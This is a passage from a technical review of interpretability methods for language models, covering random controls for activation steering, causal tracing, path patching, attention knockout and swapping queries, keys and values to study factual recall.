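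$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot w)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The typical component of $u$ along $w$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, each query and key has 128 entries, so the typical component is 0.088. An edit aligned with the query is about 11 times as strong along the query's direction as a random edit of equal length.

The softmax then amplifies the difference. If "France" has half of a head's attention and an aligned change to its key lowers its score by 4, its attention weight falls from 50% to 1.8%. A random change of the same length typically moves the score by 0.35, which puts the weight near 41% or 59%. Random changes are as likely to raise the weight as to lower it, so the effects of single draws nearly cancel when averaged over many draws, and the spread of the results is more informative than their mean.

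No single length for the random vector makes the two edits equivalent. Making it 11 times longer would give it the same component along the query, but over 99% of its squared length would lie in other directions, where it could cause other damage.

The imbalance is larger in the residual stream, where states have thousands of entries. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) added vectors that made Qwen3-4B more or less likely to decline a question, and report that random vectors had no such effect. The model's states have 2,560 entries, so a random vector of the same length would typically have about one fiftieth of its length along any given direction. The result rules out the idea that adding any vector of that length makes the model decline, but it would have been the same if the chosen vector had been only roughly right.

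The same problem affects experiments that remove a direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted the component of the residual stream along a chosen direction in all 80 layers of a model. Deleting a random direction instead barely changed the behaviour under study, which appeared in 19 of 50 answers, compared with 21 without any edit. The paper also checked whether the random deletion had any effect on the text, and found that 42 of the 50 answers had changed. This check is useful because a control that changes nothing would make any real edit look specific. However, the two deletions probably removed different amounts. Both directions had length 1, but the amount removed depends on how much of the state lies along each direction. For a random direction, this is typically only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the state's length, where $d$ is the state's dimension.

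### Stricter controls in an audit of steering

The most developed controls come from 2026 audits of activation steering, a method that adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The vector usually comes from contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in activations across pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, audited a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less ready to agree with a user who is wrong. Before scoring any behaviour, they scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, instead of matching the vectors by length. They measured this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. They aimed for values between 0.09 and 0.11. Shifting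 a choice between two words from 50/50 to about 71/29 gives a divergence of 0.1.

For small edits, the disruption $\kappa$ from adding a vector $v$ with scale $c$ is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$, and so very different effects on unrelated text. Fixing $\kappa$ removes this difference. What remains is the question of interest, whether the vector moves the behaviour more than other vectors that disturb the model as much.

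Luo and colleagues then drew 320 vectors from each of three families. The first contained random directions in the whole space. The second was confined to the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most. They made the third by randomly swapping the two members of each example pair before averaging, which scrambles the labels but keeps the data and method the same. The real vector raised their score, the difference between two answers' logits, by 4.232.

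| Family of random vectors | Typical cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that matched or exceeded the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | 0.014 | 2.349 | 0 of 320 |
| Main activation subspace | 0.338 | 3.841 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 4.115 | 4 of 320 |

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first two figures agree well with the $1/\sqrt{d}$ argument. A typical cosine of 0.014 is expected with about 5,000 dimensions, and 0.338 is close to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354. A random vector is a much stronger comparison when it is restricted to the dimensions that the model uses most.

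Even in the first family, the random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect, although they were almost exactly perpendicular to the real vector. Part of the apparent success of steering therefore came from disturbing the model at all. Without random controls that caused equal disruption, this part would have counted as evidence for the vector.

The shuffled labels are harder to interpret because shuffling can produce a vector close to the real one. If all the differences between paired examples lay along one line, swapping some pairs would reverse some differences, but the average would stay on that line. After rescaling, it would be either the real vector or its exact opposite. The actual differences only roughly share a line, but a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that exceeded the real effect had cosines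 between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were very similar to the real vector. Using more pairs would not necessarily solve this, because the average's component along the shared line and its other components shrink at the same rate.

A random direction in the whole space is thus too unlike the real vector to be a strict control, while shuffling labels can reproduce much of the vector being tested. Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the real vector passed against the first two families but narrowly failed against the third. They also found that vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the real effect. The vector's effect does depend on its direction, but many other vectors would have worked nearly as well.

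A test that nothing can pass would also be uninformative, so Luo and colleagues ran a variant of the test on vectors that switch the model from English to French and should obviously work. These vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Results from other steering audits

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied similar controls more widely, to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This gave 109 combinations of layer and strength, each fixed before the final test. The steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length moved it by about 0.001. Controls using shuffled labels and vectors of equal disruption also had average effects close to zero.

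Those averages make the effect look more uniform than it was. Raj also counted how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 random draws. With draws from shuffled labels, it did so in 72.5% of settings, but in only 53% for Llama 3.1. Pooled across the four models, the figures were about 84% for draws matched on disruption and 96% for draws matched on length. The mean effect of shuffled vectors can still be near zero because they push the behaviour up about as often as down, and some push it almost as far as the real vector does.

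The near-zero averages seem to conflict with the 26.5% that Luo and colleagues found. This may be because Raj counted movement towards the intended side, and included settings that raised each behaviour and settings that lowered it. If disturbing a model always pushed it towards the same answer, the effect would count as a gain in half of these settings and a loss in the other half, so it would largely cancel out in the average.

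Raj's results also show that whether two perturbations are equally disruptive depends on the text used to measure disruption. The settings chosen to limit losses to 3% on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning still raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10 percentage points on average. Most of the individual mathematics results, however, were too uncertain to confirm a loss.

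Even if the edit had a larger effect than every random control, that would not show what the edit controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". These vectors moved the models towards the intended answer far more than random vectors of equal length did. When the letters were reassigned, the vectors still favoured the originally correct letter under all five new assignments, while their effect on the intended meaning was weaker and in two cases reversed. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of this letter preference, which is another reason to distrust length as a measure of dose.

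Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested their vectors on users who were right as well as users who were wrong. In three of four tests, the vector made the model better at resisting false claims and worse at accepting true ones. It seems to have made the model disagree more often whether or not the user was right, and no random control would have revealed this. In research on recall, erasing a key could similarly lower the probability of "Paris" because the model has become worse at naming any city. To detect this, a researcher has to apply the same edit to prompts about other countries and other kinds of fact.

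All three audits concern the residual stream, and their numbers do not transfer directly to queries, keys and values. The vectors in a single head have fewer dimensions, so a random direction is a stronger control there, at one eleventh of the aligned strength instead of one fiftieth or less. Equal disruption may be harder to achieve, because saturated heads shift their attention abruptly and there may be no scale at which a random change to a key has exactly the required effect. Even in the residual stream, Raj found a suitable scale for only 94.7% of the random vectors overall and 82% in Mistral.

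### How many random draws are enough

The simplest test ranks the real edit among the random ones. Suppose a researcher makes $B$ random edits, and $k$ of them have an effect at least as large as the real one. The one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If the real edit were no different from the $B$ random ones, its chance of having the largest effect would be $1/(B+1)$. With five random edits, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence even when the real edit has a larger effect than all five. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random edits, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

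Raj used 20 random draws per setting, so a vector with no special property would have exceeded all of them about 5% of the time. Such a vector would therefore have passed the 97.5th percentile more often than the expected 2.5% of the time, and Raj treats the percentages as descriptive. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* reran two of its comparisons with 250 draws, which lowered the smallest possible p-value from 0.048 to 0.004.

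Correcting for several tests increases the number of random draws required. Luo and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they could not have met their threshold of 0.01 regardless of the vector's effect. They calculated that they needed at least 299 draws. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and testing each one separately and correcting for all 144 tests would require 2,879 draws to reach 0.05.

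A random control needs several random sets of heads, no matter how many prompts are used. Testing a thousand prompts on one set gives a precise estimate for that set but no information about how other sets would behave. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, perturbing the selected OLMo heads appeared to do twice as much damage as perturbing a single random set, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when the comparison used ten random sets.

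A small number of random draws can support a stronger conclusion if their effects follow a normal distribution. With five draws, the effect being tested then reaches the 0.05 level if it lies about 2.3 standard deviations beyond their mean. But normality is hard to check with five values, and often many edits to a model are harmless while a few are disastrous. The OLMo heads would fail this test anyway, because they were only about 1.3 standard deviations worse than the average of the ten random sets, which had a standard deviation of 18.1 points.

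The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap. *Copying Before Suppression* obtained p = 0.005 on its first measure, although the best control came within 1% of the selected heads. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) could report only p < 0.01 because it used 100 draws for each of four models. But removing its selected heads changed the measured effect by 12% to 24%, while removing random heads changed it by about 0% on average, with a standard deviation of 1% or less. The second result is much more convincing, even though its reported bound on p is higher than the first paper's p-value.

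These calculations are invalid if the researcher picks the heads and tests them on the same prompts. The head with the largest effect out of 144 will exceed most random heads on those prompts even if all the differences are noise. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* avoided this by choosing five heads on one set of prompts and comparing them with 1,000 random draws on another. The chosen heads still had a much larger effect than the controls, with a p-value of 0.001.

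### A checklist for experiments on attention

The following questions apply to any claim that a query, key, value or head is important for recalling a fact.

1. Did the researchers make a random version of the same edit, on the same kind of vector and in the same layers?
2. Did they match the dose by its effect on attention or on unrelated text, or only by the number of edited parts or the length of a vector?
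3. Did the random edit change the model's output at all?
4. Did they make enough random draws for the number of tests, and how far outside the spread of those draws does the real effect lie?
5. Did they choose what to edit on different prompts from those they used for the comparison?
6. Could the measure still register further damage, or had the model already reached the floor?
7. Did the edit harm the chosen fact more than it harmed other facts and ordinary text?

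## Locating the heads and layers involved in a fact

A researcher has to choose a head before erasing a key, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers narrow the choice either by observing the model as it runs normally or by changing something inside it and measuring the effect on the answer. These methods often identify different parts as important, partly because they test different things.

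Most of the findings come from GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-2, released between 2019 and 2023. The main exception is Choe and colleagues' comparison of 17 models, including newer ones with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Observing what a head reads and writes

The simplest evidence is the attention pattern. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that Llama-2 tended to answer correctly when attention carried larger vectors from the subject, which is a reason to look for heads that read from the subject. Some studies use other scores, such as how strongly keywords activate a head's keys, how often the head copies from the prompt, or whether it favours stored knowledge over the prompt. None of these scores shows that the model needs the head for a particular fact.

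Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, Chughtai and colleagues split its contribution to the answer's logit by the token it came from:

$$c_j = a_j\, v_j W_O\, u$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$, $v_j$ is its value, and $u$ is the answer's column of the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation treated as a fixed rescaling. For "The capital of France is", this gives separate numbers for how much the head contributes to "Paris" by attending to "France" and by attending to "capital".

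They averaged these contributions over prompts with the same relation and used the averages to define the three types of head they found in Pythia-2.8b. A head is a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. One subject head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" but no other sport. Another, in layer 17, promotes many facts about a country, including its currency and cities. A relation head in layer 13 contributes to prompts about sports and countries. Erasing any of these heads could therefore affect more facts than the one under study.

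Geva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weights alone. They multiplied a head's value and output matrices by the model's vocabulary vectors to see which tokens the head would promote for a given input token. They found links between subjects and answers in 150 heads of GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads encoded hundreds of these links.

Direct attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the answer. If a head moves information about France to another token, where a later head uses it, the method attributes little or none of the answer to the first head. Splitting a head's effect by token can also mislead. Chughtai and colleagues found that information about the subject spreads to the relation tokens, so a contribution that seems to come from "capital" may have originated in "France". They consider the method less reliable for longer prompts, where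 more of this spreading can happen.

Patching the strongest relation heads also caused no drop in performance on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject. This does not show that the model can do without these heads, because a replacement output from a prompt about Italy's capital, for example, would still promote capitals.

### Causal tracing

Researchers have to change an activation to find out whether it can affect the answer. Causal tracing, the method used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compares three runs of the model. The clean run is unmodified. The corrupted run adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The restoration run keeps the noise but sets one hidden state to its value from the clean run.

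If $P[o]$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise is

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

and the indirect effect of the state $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$, is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so restoring a state that brought the probability back to 0.462 would give a score of one half.

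A high score means that the restored state carries enough information to recover some of the answer while the subject's embeddings remain corrupted. It does not show that the state is necessary, since other states may carry the same information, or that the fact is stored there. Restoring the last token's state after the final layer always recovers the whole answer, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. Meng and colleagues were therefore not surprised by the strong effects late in the network, but they were surprised by those in the middle layers at the last subject token.

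### How the corruption and the measure affect the result

Noise three times as large as the embeddings' normal spread produces inputs that never occurred in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this noise with a milder corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replaced subjects. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

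On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the replacement method gave the sharper result, and Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak is an illusion. But they found signs that noise disrupts how heads work as well as removing information. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy the name. On average over 500 such sentences, 58% of their attention went to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept the same pattern with the names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% on one and 21% on the other.

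They then restored the values of earlier heads that guide the copying heads. This recovered the full logit difference between the names after a replacement but only about half of it after noise, even though the restored values were equally clean in both cases. A component can therefore seem unimportant in causal tracing because the noise has broken something else it depends on.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the last subject token with those at the subject's middle tokens. With replaced subjects, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had larger effects than the middle tokens by probability but smaller effects by logit difference.

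One reason is that equal changes in logits can produce unequal changes in probability. Raising the answer's logit by 2 lifts a probability of 0.001 to 0.007, but a probability of 0.30 to 0.76. Probability also cannot fall below zero, so measuring it can fail to reveal heads that work against the right answer. In the sentences about names, replacement left the right name with an average probability of 0.03. A head that lowered it further could change the score by 0.03 at most, and one of the two known heads of this kind went undetected.

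Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it ignores heads that promote all names equally, but Chughtai and colleagues criticise it for this same property in studies of recall.

Many studies restore or block several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the pattern look sharper. Restoring three, five or ten feed-forward layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Such a result applies to the group of layers, not to the middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, advise trying single layers first.

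### Severing and path patching

Suppose restoring the state of "France" at layer 5 brings back the answer "Paris". The state may already hold the answer, or it may help only because feed-forward layers 6, 7 and 8 can now process a clean state. Meng and colleagues distinguished these cases by severing the later feed-forward layers from the restored state. They restored the clean state but forced those layers, at the subject token, to keep the outputs recorded in the corrupted run.

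The lowest layers then lost their effect, while the effect of higher layers changed little. Early states therefore seem to help recall mainly through the feed-forward layers that follow. Severing attention made no comparable difference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats this as confirmation of the role of the middle feed-forward layers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that the work on MEMIT, a method for rewriting up to 10,000 facts at once, used the same test.

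However, severing may understate the role of attention. Restoring one token at one layer guarantees a clean state only there. The next feed-forward layer at that token receives mostly clean input, so severing it by holding its output at the corrupted value has a large effect. The next attention layer also reads the subject's other tokens, which are still corrupted. Its output may already be close to the corrupted value, so severing it has less effect, even if the model relies on it in a normal run.

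Path patching is more selective because it changes only what one component passes to one other component. Suppose head A in layer 10 writes to the state of "is", and head B in layer 15 computes its query from that state. The researcher recomputes B's query as if A had processed a prompt about Italy, while every other component receives A's original output. If "Paris" becomes less likely, A influences the answer through B's query. The same test on B's keys or values can show whether A affects where B attends or what it collects.

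The drawback of path patching is the number of possible paths. A model with 1,024 heads in 32 layers has more than 500,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head, each with three vectors to test. Researchers therefore work backwards from heads that affect the answer directly. Ordinary patching takes less compute but can miss many of the relevant heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the task with names, they failed to detect most of the heads that copy the right name, although almost all their methods found these heads when they corrupted the first two names instead. They conclude that finding the full set takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

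### Blocking attention and knocking out modules

Attention knockout, the method of Geva and colleagues, tests where information travels rather than where it is present. They mask the attention between chosen positions in every head of a layer, but point out that information can get around the block. If the model has already moved facts about "France" to "capital" or "is" in an earlier layer, blocking the direct route from "France" in a later layer does not stop them. They therefore block several neighbouring layers at a time.

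A second experiment, on GPT-2 XL, combined the blocks with a test of whether at least one attention layer's update promotes the final answer above every other token.

| What the last token cannot attend to | Prompts on which attention promotes the answer most |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% |
| All other tokens | 31.5% |
| The last subject token only | 37.7% |
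| Itself only | 39.4% |
| The last subject token and itself | 32.8% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |

Blocking the subject has a large effect, but so does blocking the rest of the prompt, or even the last token's attention to itself. The first two results alone do not distinguish the subject from the rest of the prompt. The last two rows are more informative because they show that the last subject token and the last token together support extraction more often than all the other tokens do. This fits the claim that the necessary information is concentrated in those two tokens.

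Blocking random tokens that receive a similar share of attention would make a better comparison. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first. If no start marker precedes it, its first token is probably an attention sink, so blocking the subject hides the name and also redistributes much of the head's attention. Zeroing the values, which Geva and colleagues describe as having effectively the same blocking effect, leaves the attention weights in place, so running both interventions would help separate the loss of the name from the redistribution.

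In another experiment, they fed later attention layers an earlier, less processed version of the subject's states. This lowered the rate at which attention extracted the answer by up to 50%. The same edit to the other tokens, which served as a control, had a weaker effect. The subject's states therefore seem to need more processing before attention can extract the answer from them.

Module knockout, which has been used to compare feed-forward and attention layers at the subject, is cruder because it zeroes a layer's entire output at one token. A large effect may mean only that the output is necessary for processing any word in that position.

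### Where false answers go wrong

Causal tracing usually starts from facts that a model gets right. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, instead studied factual hallucinations in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. From about 80,000 prompts, they selected those where a model's most likely capitalised word was not the start of the right answer.

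They divided the errors by whether the model had retrieved the right answer at the subject. If any feed-forward output at the last subject token ranked the answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they attributed the error to a later failure to extract the answer. Otherwise, they attributed the error to an early failure to retrieve knowledge about the subject.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors from early retrieval | Errors from late extraction |
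|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

If this division is right, better attention in the upper layers could correct many of Llama-2's errors but far fewer of GPT-J's. The division is only approximate, though, because the top 1% for Llama-2 is 320 tokens, and a model could rank "London" among them for any British subject without knowing that a particular writer was born there.

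Yu and colleagues ran a causal test that reversed causal tracing. They searched for random noise on the subject that made a model favour the right answer, then moved single activations between the original and noisy runs. The results suggested that early failures involve low feed-forward layers and late failures involve attention in upper layers.

Their selection of noise weakens this test because, among many random draws, some will favour the right answer by chance without repairing anything. Their stated cut-off is also generous. It requires the log of the ratio of the false answer's probability to the true answer's to be below 1, so the false answer can still be up to 2.7 times as likely as the true one. Repeating the patches with noise that did not help would show how much the selection matters.

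### Comparing 17 models

Choe and colleagues tested whether the account based on GPT models holds more widely. Their 17 models range from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to models with 14 billion. They include Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and versions of both that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. For each model, they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

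They first repeated causal tracing, with noise of three standard deviations. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feed-forward layers had the larger effects. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers had notably strong effects. These effects were concentrated mostly in layer 4, according to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all layers contribute equally.

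They then severed the layers in which each model's effects were most concentrated. This did not greatly reduce the effect of restoring the subject's state, although it should have if Qwen's recall depends on early attention.

| Model | Early layers with strong restoration effects | Reduction after severing attention | Reduction after severing feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Feed-forward | 31.32% | 69.52% |
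| Llama 3.2 1B | Feed-forward | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers dominate in all four models, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, the reverse of what restoration suggests. Choe and colleagues argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. Another possible explanation is that the neighbouring tokens are corrupted. Restoring an attention output brings in clean information that the layer gathered from the whole subject, while severing it in a run where most of the subject is still corrupted removes much less. Both results could then be correct, because they measure different things.

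In a knockout experiment, they zeroed the attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token over five consecutive layers and took the 50 tokens that the model then ranked highest. They counted how many of these were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They measured closeness with a separate language model and treated a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. For example, "combat" matches "fight" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68).

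Knocking out early feed-forward layers substantially lowered the score in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while knocking out early attention layers did so in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and its DeepSeek derivative. The paper plots these drops without stating their values, so it is hard to judge how much more attention matters than the feed-forward layers. The score also measures how many of the subject's associations remain, not whether the model can still answer the question, so a model could lose half of its associations with France and still answer "Paris".

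The larger set of models shows a less tidy division between families:

- In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention also had a significant effect.
- In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop.
- Across the Qwen models, restoration implicated both attention and feed-forward layers.
- In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen, both knockouts had an effect, and the 7-billion version gave inconsistent results.

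Choe and colleagues tested whether the Qwen pattern arises simply because early attention assembles names that span several tokens before the model retrieves anything. They built 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention still had stronger effects in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-style ones, so assembling names cannot be the whole explanation. In all the models they tested this way, the token just after the subject also became more important.

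If a single-token subject is the first token of the prompt, each head at that position can attend only to that token, with a weight of one. Changing the query or key there therefore cannot alter the head's output at that position. Any contribution from attention there must come through the value and output projections, which would make values more sensitive to perturbation than queries or keys.

They also compared feed-forward layer size, number of heads, use of grouped-query attention, and vocabulary, but no single factor predicted the pattern. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for instance, both use grouped-query attention but gave opposite results. DeepSeek's versions generally resembled the models they came from in the restoration tests, which suggests that further training on R1's outputs did not cause the difference.

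The evidence supports a role for early attention at the subject in several Qwen-based models, but it does not establish that the facts are stored there. Choe and colleagues describe no random control that matches the size of the removed outputs, and early layers can be important for any text. Zhang and Nanda note that the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Substituting a similar subject instead of adding noise would show whether the restoration result depends on unfamiliar inputs.

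### Location and editing

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, that should also be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues chose layers for their editing method, ROME, partly on this basis. ROME rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one feed-forward layer, by default layer 6 in GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing effect was related to the success of editing it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, the strongest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, far from the layers that people usually edit, but ROME still edited these facts successfully. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly opposite to the expected direction, and in most other layers it was near zero.

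The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for any factor to predict.

Hase and colleagues also ran tests in which tracing had a better chance of helping. They tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, on five tasks, among them erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing effects were most clearly related to editing success when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

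The original ROME study conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why an edit need not match the traced location. But edits also worked outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what the model accumulates over five or ten others. They find this surprising because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and they leave it unexplained.

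They still see some use in causal tracing. It drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than another. They conclude that tracing finds where a model carries information during a run, which is not necessarily where an intervention can best change the answer.

Their edits changed feed-forward weights, so the result does not carry over directly to queries, keys and values, but it does affect how researchers should interpret edits to attention. If erasing a key in a traced head removes the answer "Paris", that alone does not confirm the tracing result, because erasing keys in heads with low tracing scores might remove it too.

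## Swapping queries, keys and values between prompts

Patching usually replaces a whole hidden state or a component's whole output. A narrower version replaces only the queries, keys or values computed from one prompt with those from another. Dinh and colleagues used this version to test whether the three vectors have separate roles in recall, as a theory of human memory would suggest.

### The cue, index and content hypothesis

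In 1973, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the Encoding Specificity Principle, which is that people retrieve a memory more easily when the cues around them match those present when the memory formed. For example, a song on the radio can bring back an earlier time in the listener's life (LibreTexts, *Encoding Specificity Principle*).

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes memory in terms closer to those of a transformer. In this account, the brain stores each item as a key for finding it and a value that holds its content, and people can recall only the values. As evidence, the paper cites findings that people can tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. Making the cues more familiar can also strengthen this feeling of knowing without improving recall.

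Dinh and colleagues apply the idea to attention layers. They propose that queries encode retrieval cues, keys index memories by those cues, and values hold the content. If a query matches a key and the content is present, the model recalls the fact. If the match fails, the model forgets, much as people do when a word is on the tip of their tongue. They conjecture that the model hallucinates when the match succeeds but the content is missing.

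Evidence that values carry the answer to the last token does not show that attention layers store the fact permanently, because the model computes the value of "France" while processing the prompt, partly from attributes that earlier feed-forward layers added. This ambiguity affects all the results.

### The experiment and its results

The experiment used seven open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and GPT-NeoX. Dinh and colleagues paired each factual prompt from CounterFact with counterfactual prompts of the same length in tokens, so that every vector had a counterpart at the same position. If we call the prompt under test the recipient and the other prompt the donor, a key swap computes

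$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{recipient}}\,K_{\text{donor}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{recipient}}$$

They swapped keys, values, or both, and only while the model processed the prompt. They then compared the first word of the output with the correct answers to both prompts.

| Swapped vectors | Result | Interpretation by Dinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Donor's answer in about 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen 2.5) of cases | The content has changed |
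| Keys and values | Donor's answer in 100% of cases in every model | The search and the content have both moved to the donor |
| Keys | Recipient's answer in about 30% to 40% of cases, without a shift to the donor's answer | The content is intact, but the model cannot find it |

Swapping values hardly raised perplexity on average. It also raised the logit on average in every model except GPT-NeoX and OLMo 2, the two that gave the donor's answer least often. Swapping both keys and values slightly lowered perplexity and raised the logit in every model. Dinh and colleagues take the results for values as a sign of "clean replacement of knowledge", but they do not specify which token's logit they measured.

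### What a full swap guarantees

The result of 100% is close to what the architecture forces. Suppose the recipient is "The capital of France is", the donor is "The capital of Italy is", and the swap covers every layer, using vectors from an undisturbed run on the donor. At the last position, both runs start with the same vector for "is", so they compute the same query in the first layer. With the donor's keys and values, that query produces the donor's attention output. The feed-forward layer then receives the same input as in the donor run, and so does the next layer. Repeating the argument through the network gives

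$$x_{\text{is}}^{\ell}(\text{swapped}) = x_{\text{is}}^{\ell}(\text{donor}) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

The final logits are therefore exactly those for Italy and don't depend on "France". If the two prompts end in different words, the recipient still contributes its last word, but all information about the subject comes from the donor. The good perplexity is also expected, since the model is in effect completing an ordinary prompt.

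Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, confirmed this kind of identity in Qwen3-4B. When they replaced one run's keys and values with another's wherever the two differed, the next-token distribution matched the other run's exactly. They call this an "architectural positive control", meaning that it checks the code and its result was almost guaranteed.

If the swap was complete, the run reproduces the donor run, so it can answer the donor prompt correctly only as often as the model normally does. Llama-2 answered only about half of Yu and colleagues' prompts correctly, so a score of 100% suggests that Dinh and colleagues used only facts the models knew, or scored the output against the models' own answers. The paper describes neither. The starting accuracy affects how large the key swap's effect is, because an accuracy of 35% is a loss of 65 percentage points if the models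 started at 100%, but only 15 if they started at 50%.

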